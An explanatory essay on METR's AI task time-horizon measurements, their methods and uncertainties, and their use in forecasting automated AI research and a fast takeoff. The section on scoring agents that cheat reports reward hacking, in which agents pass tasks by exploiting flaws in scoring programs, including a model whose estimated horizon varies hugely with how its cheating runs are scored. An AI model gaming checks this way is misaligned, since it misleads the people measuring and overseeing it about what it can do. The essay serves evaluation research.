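# AI agents' task time horizons and expectations of a faster AI takeoff

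## Background: AI takeoff and why task length seemed to matter

An AI takeoff is the period that begins once AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI. Takeoff speed is how fast AI improves during that period, and forecasters usually state it as the time left until superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task. Timelines are forecasts of when AI will first be able to do some particular thing, such as all the programming at an AI company.

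Since March 2025, arguments about both have relied heavily on one measurement. A task time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent is expected to complete at a stated success rate, most often 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent is a language model that works through a task by itself, writing code, running it and reacting to the results. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the horizon of the best agents had grown exponentially for six years. Many readers concluded that AI would soon take over AI research, and that progress would then become much faster.

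### Timelines and takeoff speed

A forecaster can change their timelines without changing their expected takeoff speed, or move the two in opposite directions. People often confuse them, since an early start and a fast rise both sound like "AI is coming quickly". The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates both. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind it, ran the simulation with his own inputs and then adjusted the output for things it left out. He moved the median timeline later, from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes and because training data might run short. But he also made the takeoff faster, raising the chance that superintelligence would arrive within three years of the full automation of coding from 43% to 60%, partly because the simulation left out the automation of hardware research, hardware production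 and the wider economy.

In the same simulation, early dates and fast takeoffs tend to go together because some inputs drive both. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI, was not sure this pattern is right. He reasoned that if automation comes late, vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated by then, and the takeoff could be extremely fast.

Takeoff estimates are also not always directly comparable, because they can use different starting points. Lifland measured takeoff from the automation of coding. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note with a rival model, measures it from the later point when AI can do all of AI research, and counts everything before that as part of timelines. A takeoff that lasts three years by Lifland's definition could be much shorter by METR's.

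### Why forecasters watch AI research

AI might do much more than most inventions to speed up its own improvement, because the work of improving AI is largely done at a computer: writing code, running experiments on large numbers of chips, reading the results and deciding what to try next. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez explains that if a company can hand much of its coding and experimenting to its AI, the next and more powerful model arrives sooner. That model does even more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement (RSI), and they call it an intelligence explosion if it continues until AI far exceeds human ability.

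Chris Painter, METR's president, told The New York Times that the most likely path to an intelligence explosion is the full automation of AI research and development. When the reporter asked METR's researchers for the chance that one would start in 2026, their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%.

The loop also need not keep accelerating, because ideas get harder to find and experiments need chips as well as programmers. Runs of the AI Futures simulation range from superintelligence within months of research being automated to a fizzle, in which progress mostly stalls until someone adds computing power.

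The AI Futures Project splits the broad idea of "automated AI research" into two milestones. The first is an automated coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build human-level AI. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a company with such an AI as one that would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The second, later milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which can do all of AI research and leaves human researchers with nothing to add. To get from the first milestone to the second, an AI needs research taste equal to the top human researcher's, meaning the ability to set a direction, pick the experiments worth running and learn from the results.

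An automated coder makes experiments quicker to write, but the company still has a limited number of chips to run them on. Better research taste gets more out of each run, so the AI Futures Project expects the fastest takeoffs to come mainly from improvements in taste. METR's original tasks, however, mostly tested programming and similar technical skills. When METR later tried some tasks that call for judgment, it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

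### What forecasters lacked before March 2025

Forecasters had plenty of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks for AI, but no trend line that connected them. Second Thoughts' essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI models learned to ace each benchmark almost as soon as researchers introduced it, and someone then wrote a harder one whose scores nobody could compare with the old. A person looking at speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have guessed the scores for 2015, but would have had no way to predict that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. High scores were also weak evidence that a model was useful. By 2018, language models beat people on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still no help with most tasks.

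In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 could barely produce a coherent paragraph, while by early 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write complex programs. No existing benchmark was both easy enough to measure GPT-2's ability and hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time-horizon measurements, also points out that benchmark writers often pick problems that current models fail, which skews any comparison with people.

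So forecasters used substitutes, and some asked experts. The AI Futures Project notes that a 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations, though the two questions are similar. Other forecasters compared computers with the brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train something like a human brain, and her report gave a median of 2050. The AI Futures Project thinks these brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record. But they track the supply of computing power, so forecasters needed another way to estimate how much AI could do in a given year.

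METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, began in 2023, when its staff split off from another AI safety nonprofit. In 2026 it had about 30 people in Berkeley, California. Its money comes mainly from private philanthropies; the large AI companies give it free computing credits, but no cash, in exchange for help testing their models. METR got around the benchmark problem by grading each task by how long it takes a skilled person, a scale that works for any task. Kwa and colleagues credit the AI researcher Richard Ngo with proposing the idea and mention similar concepts in earlier work by Joseph Carlsmith and by Cotra, who has since joined METR. METR put the idea into practice by timing people on the tasks.

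"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" reported that the length of software tasks the best agents complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Kwa and colleagues wrote that if the finding carried over to real software work, AI would be able within five years to automate many software tasks that then took a person a month.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) shows how much time horizons have grown in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-3.5, the model in the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The agent had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which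 left METR with little evidence of the upper limit of its ability.

### From the chart to a fast takeoff

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, published an early version of the argument in the week that METR released the chart. He called it perhaps the most important single piece of evidence for short timelines, and he named AI that can do AI research as the threshold that matters. The full argument has four steps:

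1. The time horizon of the best agents doubles at a steady rate, or at a rising one.
2. At some length of horizon, an agent can do the work of a research engineer at an AI company.
3. Extending the trend to that length therefore gives a date for automated AI research.
4. From that date on, AI speeds up its own improvement.

Steps 1 to 3 give a timeline. Only step 4 concerns takeoff speed, and METR's chart has no data on that step. Someone can accept the trend and the date and still expect a slow takeoff, for instance because experiments will have to wait for chips.

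The words "or at a rising one" in step 1 matter more than they seem to. The AI Futures model has a setting for whether each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. METR's research note criticizes the model because this setting alone can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. According to the note, probably nobody can determine the right value, because the time horizon is too poorly defined.

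Step 2 is a guess about a kind of agent that nobody has yet observed. METR (2026) has warned that speculation about horizons of months or years is fraught. Its tasks at the time were all self-contained, while most months-long jobs that people do require collaboration, so it is unclear what a three-year horizon would let an AI do. Kokotajlo wondered in December 2025 whether an automated coder would need a horizon of one month at 80% success or one of 100 years. Those two horizons are about ten doublings apart, which would take six years if the horizon doubles every seven months and more than three if it doubles every four. The date in step 3 is therefore uncertain by years even if the trend is perfectly regular.

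The best-known version of the whole argument is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025. One of the timelines models behind it extended the time-horizon trend. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the scenario: coding agents become good enough in 2027 to substantially speed up AI research, the intelligence explosion passes human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. Kokotajlo's own median for the explosion had already shifted to 2028, later than in the scenario, and other team members' medians ran into the early 2030s. The post suggests reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile of speed.

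Kokotajlo also wrote at the end of 2025 that he expected little evidence about takeoff speed in 2026, but some arrived that November, when METR published the results of an 11-week study inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that benchmark scores of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This is the sort of effect that step 4 requires, though human researchers still ran the process. Rodriguez points out that Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning for the attribution from the public report, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust.

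### How the chart spread

The chart reached people outside AI research almost at once, and it was often read as showing more than the study had found. Second Thoughts complained that readers widely took it as confirmation that AI would replace most workers within five years, although the study covered only technical and reasoning tasks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, similarly objected to social media posts that applied the result to tasks in general, which METR had not done. Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wrote in 2025 that the benchmark introduced many people to the idea that AI will matter a great deal. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes Wang to show how widely known the benchmark had become, then argues that it gives almost no information about whether AI will replace knowledge workers or endanger anyone.

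By 2026, Wall Street was also following the chart. The New York Times article in The Indian Express describes investors studying it for signs that the AI boom is fading or speeding up. The article also reports that some people credit the chart with holding up the global stock market, which the reporter thought only a slight exaggeration. He offers no evidence that share prices respond to the chart, but the remark suggests how seriously people took it.

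The dispute continues. On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they are getting harder to measure. A day later, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on the trend greatly overstate what agents can do on real work inside OpenAI and Google.

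According to the journalist Derek Thompson, Sydney Von Arx of METR told MIT Technology Review that people were reading too much into the graph in a number of ways. A 12-hour horizon means that an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 12 hours, however long the agent takes. The most common mistake is to read the chart as a record of how long AI can work before it makes errors. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *The Future of Work Just Changed* (2026) presents it this way and puts the current figure at nearly an hour, although Lee reported 12 hours that year.

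## How a task time horizon is measured

To measure time horizons, Kwa and colleagues put together a set of software tasks, timed skilled people on them, had AI agents attempt each task several times, and fitted a curve that relates an agent's success rate to the time a person needs. METR has changed the task set twice since then, partly because few of the tasks were still too hard for the newest agents.

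### The tasks

The 2025 study used 170 tasks from three collections, a set that METR now calls Time Horizon 1.0, or TH1. Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 of the tasks, each a single step in a software developer's work that takes a person 1 to 30 seconds. They needed these to measure models from before 2023. Another 97 tasks came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours. The last 7 came from RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research engineering, and each has a fixed length of eight hours.

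One of the shortest tasks is a multiple-choice question about which of the files "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" and "run.md" is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. In a 56-minute task, the agent gets examples of data in two formats and has to work out the rules for converting one into the other, then write a Python script that applies them. An eight-hour task starts from a working program that tests trading strategies on past data. The agent has to make it about 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics chip, without breaking any of its existing features.

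All the tasks are self-contained, and a program scores every result. Some tasks are scored on a scale, and Kwa and colleagues converted these scores to a pass or a fail by setting a threshold at human performance. For RE-Bench, the threshold is the average score people reached in runs of seven to nine hours.

### The human times

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks. They averaged about five years of relevant experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. According to METR's web page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible.

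The study used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. People nearly always succeeded at the very short tasks (236 of 249 attempts), but on HCAST and RE-Bench they succeeded in only 286 of 558. Kwa and colleagues kept the successful attempts and took the geometric mean of their times as the length of the task. For two attempts, that means multiplying the times and taking the square root. Attempts of one hour and four hours therefore give a length of two hours, while an ordinary average would give two and a half. This keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. Researchers estimated the length of the 21 HCAST tasks that had no human times.

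### The agent runs

Each agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and returns the results of its actions. Kwa and colleagues tested 12 models that were at the frontier when they came out, between 2019 and 2025, and 4 that were close to it. Each agent attempted each task about eight times.

METR now launches six runs per task. Its staff first try the model on a small separate set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Then they run the main set, limiting how long the agent may work and how much text it may generate. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks because the infrastructure breaks and staff have to restart some runs.

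An agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, but its speed does not affect its horizon.

### From pass rates to a horizon

For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the logarithms are base 2, their difference is the number of doublings between *t* and *h*.

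Suppose a hypothetical agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the difference between the logarithms is 2, and β times that is 1.2. Since exp(−1.2) is about 0.30, the predicted success rate is 1/1.30, or 77%. A four-hour task is two doublings longer, so the exponent is positive. Since exp(1.2) is about 3.32, the predicted rate is 1/4.32, or 23%. For a 60-minute task, the difference is zero and exp(0) is 1, so the rate is 1/2, or 50%. If β were 2, the agent would have the same 50% horizon, but its predicted success rate would be 98% on 15-minute tasks and 2% on four-hour ones.

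METR estimates *h* and β by finding the pair of values that makes the recorded passes and failures most likely. Some tasks are near-copies of each other, so METR groups them into families and gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as 4 unrelated tasks.

A 50% success rate at a given task length can be an average of very uneven results. GPT-5, whose horizon was then estimated at 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

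METR uses a bootstrap to get a confidence interval. It randomly draws task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, allowing repeats at each stage, and fits the curve again. After many rounds of this, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The interval mostly reflects how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the set. It leaves out error in the human times, which the calculation treats as exact.

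### TH1.1 and TH2

In January 2026 METR released TH1.1, which added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that an agent could exploit.

| | TH1 (March 2025) | TH1.1 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Very short software actions | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 5 |
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
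| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more with measured human times | 6 | 5 |

Some models' estimated horizons changed a lot. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, slightly below the bottom of its old interval. Most of the other new estimates fell within the old intervals. The recent trend became steeper because estimates went down for older models and up for recent ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

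METR also moved from its own testing software to Inspect, an open-source system developed by the UK AI Security Institute. To see how much this mattered, it ran five models on the old tasks under both systems. Switching to Inspect lowered the estimate for OpenAI's o3 from 94 minutes to 78 and raised the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 minutes to 164. The intervals around these estimates overlap heavily. METR attributes most of the change in its published estimates to the new tasks and to chance.

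In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described TH1.1 as nearly saturated, even with its longer tasks, and wrote that it would need still longer ones for stronger models.

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues introduced the next task set, TH2. According to Newsroom America, it includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended work. METR researchers scored some of this open-ended work themselves, whereas a program had scored everything in TH1. Models did worse than people on one task that involved rating philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who was about to join UC Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tasks but thought researchers needed to do much more work to understand how models perform on them.

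### Why recent estimates are imprecise

To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon, including many that the agent fails. TH1.1 has few tasks that the strongest models fail. None of its tasks takes more than 30 hours, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

This is the main reason the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee points out that the estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. Many people took this as a sign of accelerating progress, but the interval was too wide to tell whether the acceleration was real.

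In March 2026 a METR researcher tested how much the Opus 4.6 figure depended on choices in the analysis. The note (METR, 2026) first reports that METR's fitting procedure had mistakenly penalized steep curves, which made every curve a little too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The note also shows that an agent's measured horizon can fall when its results improve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When the researcher changed the data so that it passed all of them, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve can only fit failures on easy tasks by becoming flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Using other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

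METR has also published about 15% of its tasks, so a model could have seen them in training. Without these tasks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 dropped by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few RE-Bench tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 passed on every attempt after Opus 4.5 had always failed it. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate. METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

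The researcher was least sure about the human times. By the note's estimate, 80% of individual human attempts come within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates come within a factor of four. Errors of this size are likely to make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because some may rank among the longest only because the people who attempted them were slow, and the list doesn't show which ones. One attempt to correct for this lowered the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though the researcher could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

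Most of these alternatives shorten recent 50% horizons, but the results generally stay within the published intervals. METR still regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

METR had already asked readers in January 2026 to take the intervals literally. Its estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was then 4 hours and 49 minutes, and Thomas Kwa, one of the 2025 paper's main authors, said he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He thought it made little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the individual estimates, since an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon.

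### Scoring an agent that cheats

An agent can sometimes pass a task without doing it, for instance by exploiting a flaw in how the scoring program checks the answer. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches for it with language models, with keywords and by hand. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores.

In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. Counting a cheat as a failure lowers the horizon, though the agent might have been able to do the task honestly, while counting it as a success raises the horizon by giving the agent credit for work it didn't do.

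The choice matters so much because there are few long tasks. If an agent passes most of them, the curve is still above 50% at the longest task, and the horizon comes from extending the curve beyond the data. Both higher figures are far above 30 hours, the length of the longest task in TH1.1. I would treat them only as evidence that the task set can't measure this model's horizon well.

### Whether length measures difficulty

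Marcus and his co-author Ernest Davis object that the time a person needs for a task does not show how hard the task is. Some work takes a long time only because there is a lot of it, and some quick tasks are difficult for a machine.

METR wants the long tasks it chooses to be coherent units of work, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. A thousand one-hour math problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

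Kwa and colleagues found that models' average success rate fell fairly regularly as the time humans needed for a task rose, with the logarithm of human time accounting for about 80% of the variation. But they also found that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for models.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) looked more closely at how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. They used METR's results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 to estimate each task's difficulty from the pattern of passes and failures, much as an exam board can tell which questions are hard from the answers, and then compared that difficulty with the human time.

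Over most of the range, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time, but between 2 and 30 minutes it hardly rises at all. An agent whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons have grown tenfold. Some of the growth between GPT-4 (4 minutes) and o1 (40 minutes) was probably easier to achieve than it looks on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's model, which allows for the flat stretch, also predicted held-out results better than the simple logistic version did.

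Marcus and Davis are right about individual tasks and about part of the range, but human time still predicts difficulty fairly well on METR's tasks. That may not be true of other sets of tasks. Kwa mentions that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a job and a model's success rate. Price should roughly reflect hours of work, and Kwa still doesn't know why the correlation is missing.

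### Whether METR timed the right people

Witkin objects that the people timed on the tasks are too few and too unrepresentative to support the chart. The sample is small, with about four attempts per task in TH1.1 according to Nguyen and Fithian. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's value instead.

The people were also new to the code they worked on. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of this on a few real tasks from METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that software. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. If METR had used maintainers' times for every task, the horizons could have been several times shorter.

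METR accepts this and says its human times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. It also concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people it hired. Kwa argues that consistency mattered most, since every model is measured against the same standard.

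Excluding failed attempts causes an error in the opposite direction. If someone gives up on a task after six hours, the task probably takes that person more than six hours, but METR discards the attempt. Kwa explains that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, and he agrees that including the failures would make the measured lengths longer. The AI agents would then look more capable, so leaving the failures out does not exaggerate their horizons.

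METR has pointed to similar trends on other benchmarks, but these may not be independent evidence. A critic of the chart replied in a comment at Transformer that many of the human times on those benchmarks are guesses by the people who labeled the tasks, and that AI companies train their models heavily for all of these benchmarks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026, is the most direct test of the human times. It repeated METR's analysis without treating those times as exact. One person did the work and AI wrote almost all of the code, though the code is public. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's timings were all too long or all too short, by as much as one person typically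 differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 up or down. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Overestimating the length of every task by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. If every task really takes half as long as METR thought, an agent with a measured horizon of eight hours really has a horizon of four hours, and an agent measured at one hour has a horizon of 30 minutes. The stronger agent is still three doublings ahead, and the models' release dates are the same, so the growth rate is too. Kwa makes a similar point about GPT-2, saying it hardly matters to the trend whether its horizon was half a second or three seconds. He considers the slope of the long-run trend far more important than the horizon of any single model.

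An error that grows or shrinks with task length could still change the slope. ErnestScribbler asked METR for data to check whether it had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the long tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical professional, and METR has underestimated the growth. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, worries about the long tasks that nobody has timed. If researchers guessed too high for those, METR has overestimated how much the newest agents improved. Kwa expects such errors to have little effect on the trend since 2019, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, but he agrees they could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

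## How fast the horizon has grown, and whether growth sped up

The 50% horizon grew from a few seconds at most for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 seven years later. METR first put the doubling time at seven months, but its fit to models released since 2024 gives three months. Growing from 12 hours to 167 hours, a month of full-time work, would take about 11 months at the faster rate and more than two years at the slower one.

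### The measurements

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Task set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | a few seconds at most | – | TH1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds | – | TH1 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | TH1.1 |
| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6–7.5 minutes | TH1.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes | TH1.1 |
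| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | – | TH1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes | TH1.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | TH1.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | TH1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | TH1.1, corrected |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours | – | TH1.1, corrected |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours | TH1.1, corrected |
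| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 2026 | at least 16 hours | unreliable | TH1.1, corrected |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scores cheating | – | TH1.1, corrected |

Most of the values from GPT-4 to GPT-5 come from the release notes for TH1.1, which METR published in January 2026. "Corrected" marks estimates that METR made or revised after it fixed its fitting procedure in March. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page with values from METR's data file as of October 2026. METR's January estimate for the same model was 5.3 hours.

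The estimate for GPT-2 depends entirely on the very short tasks. GPT-2's context window was too small for METR's agent software, so METR gave it a score of zero on every longer task without running it. This assumption is safe because GPT-3, a much stronger model, actually scored zero on those tasks.

The horizon has grown unevenly. Between March 2023 and May 2024 it rose only from 3.5 to 5 minutes, a difference well within either estimate's margin of error. Then it rose to an hour in nine months.

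### The doubling time and its revisions

To find the doubling time, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on such a plot means exponential growth, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the horizon doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(365/*d*) in a year, so a doubling time of 212 days means it grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year.

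| Models | Task set | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 (first paper) | TH1 | 212 days (171–249) | 3.3 times |
| 2019 to November 2025 | TH1 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | TH1 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| 2024 only (first paper) | TH1 | 104 days | 11 times |
| Since 2024 | TH1 | 109 days | 10 times |
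| Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |

METR noticed the fast recent trend before it published the first paper. In exploratory work, Kwa and colleagues measured nine models from 2023 and 2024, using only the tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench. The horizon doubled about every six months across all nine models, but about every three months among the 2024 models alone. They had just two models from 2023 and concluded that no extrapolation from so little data would be robust. So they wrote the very short tasks, which let them extend the series back to GPT-2.

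The longer series gave a doubling time of 212 days, close to the 191 days for models since 2023 with the short tasks left out. "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" therefore reports little sign that the growth rate changed over the whole period. It notes that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay above the trend line. That gap was hard to tell from noise, although it remained under changes to the method, such as giving partial credit on tasks.

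With TH1.1, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while the long-run estimate stayed at 196 days. METR had not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so it reused its old estimates for those models. The combined points fit a straight line slightly less well than before.

The March 2026 correction hardly affects these rates. It lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. The TH1.1 trend has nearly eight doublings between the start of 2024 and the release of Claude Opus 4.5, so removing a third of one lengthens the doubling time from 89 days to about 92.

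Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update found some capabilities still improving exponentially. The article gives the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months, which is close to the recent rate, but the first paper's headline figure was seven months.

### Whether the speed-up is real

The estimates for individual models are very uncertain, but that probably can't explain the faster growth since 2023. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 came out 35 months apart, and their central estimates imply a doubling time of 138 days. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was only 5 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time is 165 days. If GPT-4's horizon was also at the top of its interval, the doubling time is 195 days, still a little shorter than the first paper's 212. That combination is unlikely, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks moves all the models' estimates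 in the same direction.

It is much less clear whether growth sped up again during 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 came out about a year apart, and the central estimates of their time horizons imply a doubling time of 97 days. But the interval for Opus 4.6 alone is consistent with doubling times from 57 to 149 days.

The choice of tasks strongly affects these rates. On the TH1 tasks, GPT-4's horizon was 5.4 minutes and GPT-5's was 138 minutes, which implies a doubling time of about 187 days. On TH1.1, their horizons were 3.5 and 214 minutes, which implies a doubling time of 148 days. Both estimates use the same models and release dates, so the whole difference comes from how METR tested them.

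METR's new doubling time since 2023 is just inside the old confidence interval. But that interval shows how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 were already in TH1, so the shift is larger than the interval makes it seem. Still, the change of tasks can't account for most of the speed-up, because the old tasks also give a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, about half the long-run figure.

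The starting date also affects the estimate. A trend measured from 2024 starts at the end of the 14 months in which the horizon hardly grew, so it includes the recovery but not the slow period. The doubling time since 2023, 131 days, is therefore a fairer summary of recent growth than the 89 days measured since 2024.

Some of the fast growth in 2024 may also have been unusually easy to achieve, because most of it was between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found almost no rise in difficulty. But if this were the main cause, growth should have slowed once the horizon passed 30 minutes. Instead, the horizon rose from 1 hour to about 12 in the following year.

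#### A lasting change around 2024

One explanation is that AI developers found a better way to build agents, and that the horizon has grown along a steeper line since. The timing fits the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in December 2024.

Kwa and colleagues classified the causes of 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 had repeated an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, while o1 did so in only 2. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting an answer too early. An agent has more chances to make a mistake on a long task, so the ability to recover from mistakes should help most on long tasks. This could help explain faster growth in the time horizon, but it doesn't prove that the new rate will last, since the gains from any one improvement may run out.

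#### A temporary gain from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. According to Newsroom America's article, this has produced gains in coding and math, where a program can check the answer. A program also scores every task in METR's TH1.1, so this training should help most on tasks like these.

There is good reason to think this boost could run out. At first, developers used only a small part of their computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could multiply that part quickly without needing much more in total. Once it takes up a large share, it can't keep growing faster than the total. Progress would then return to something like the old rate, perhaps in late 2026 or 2027.

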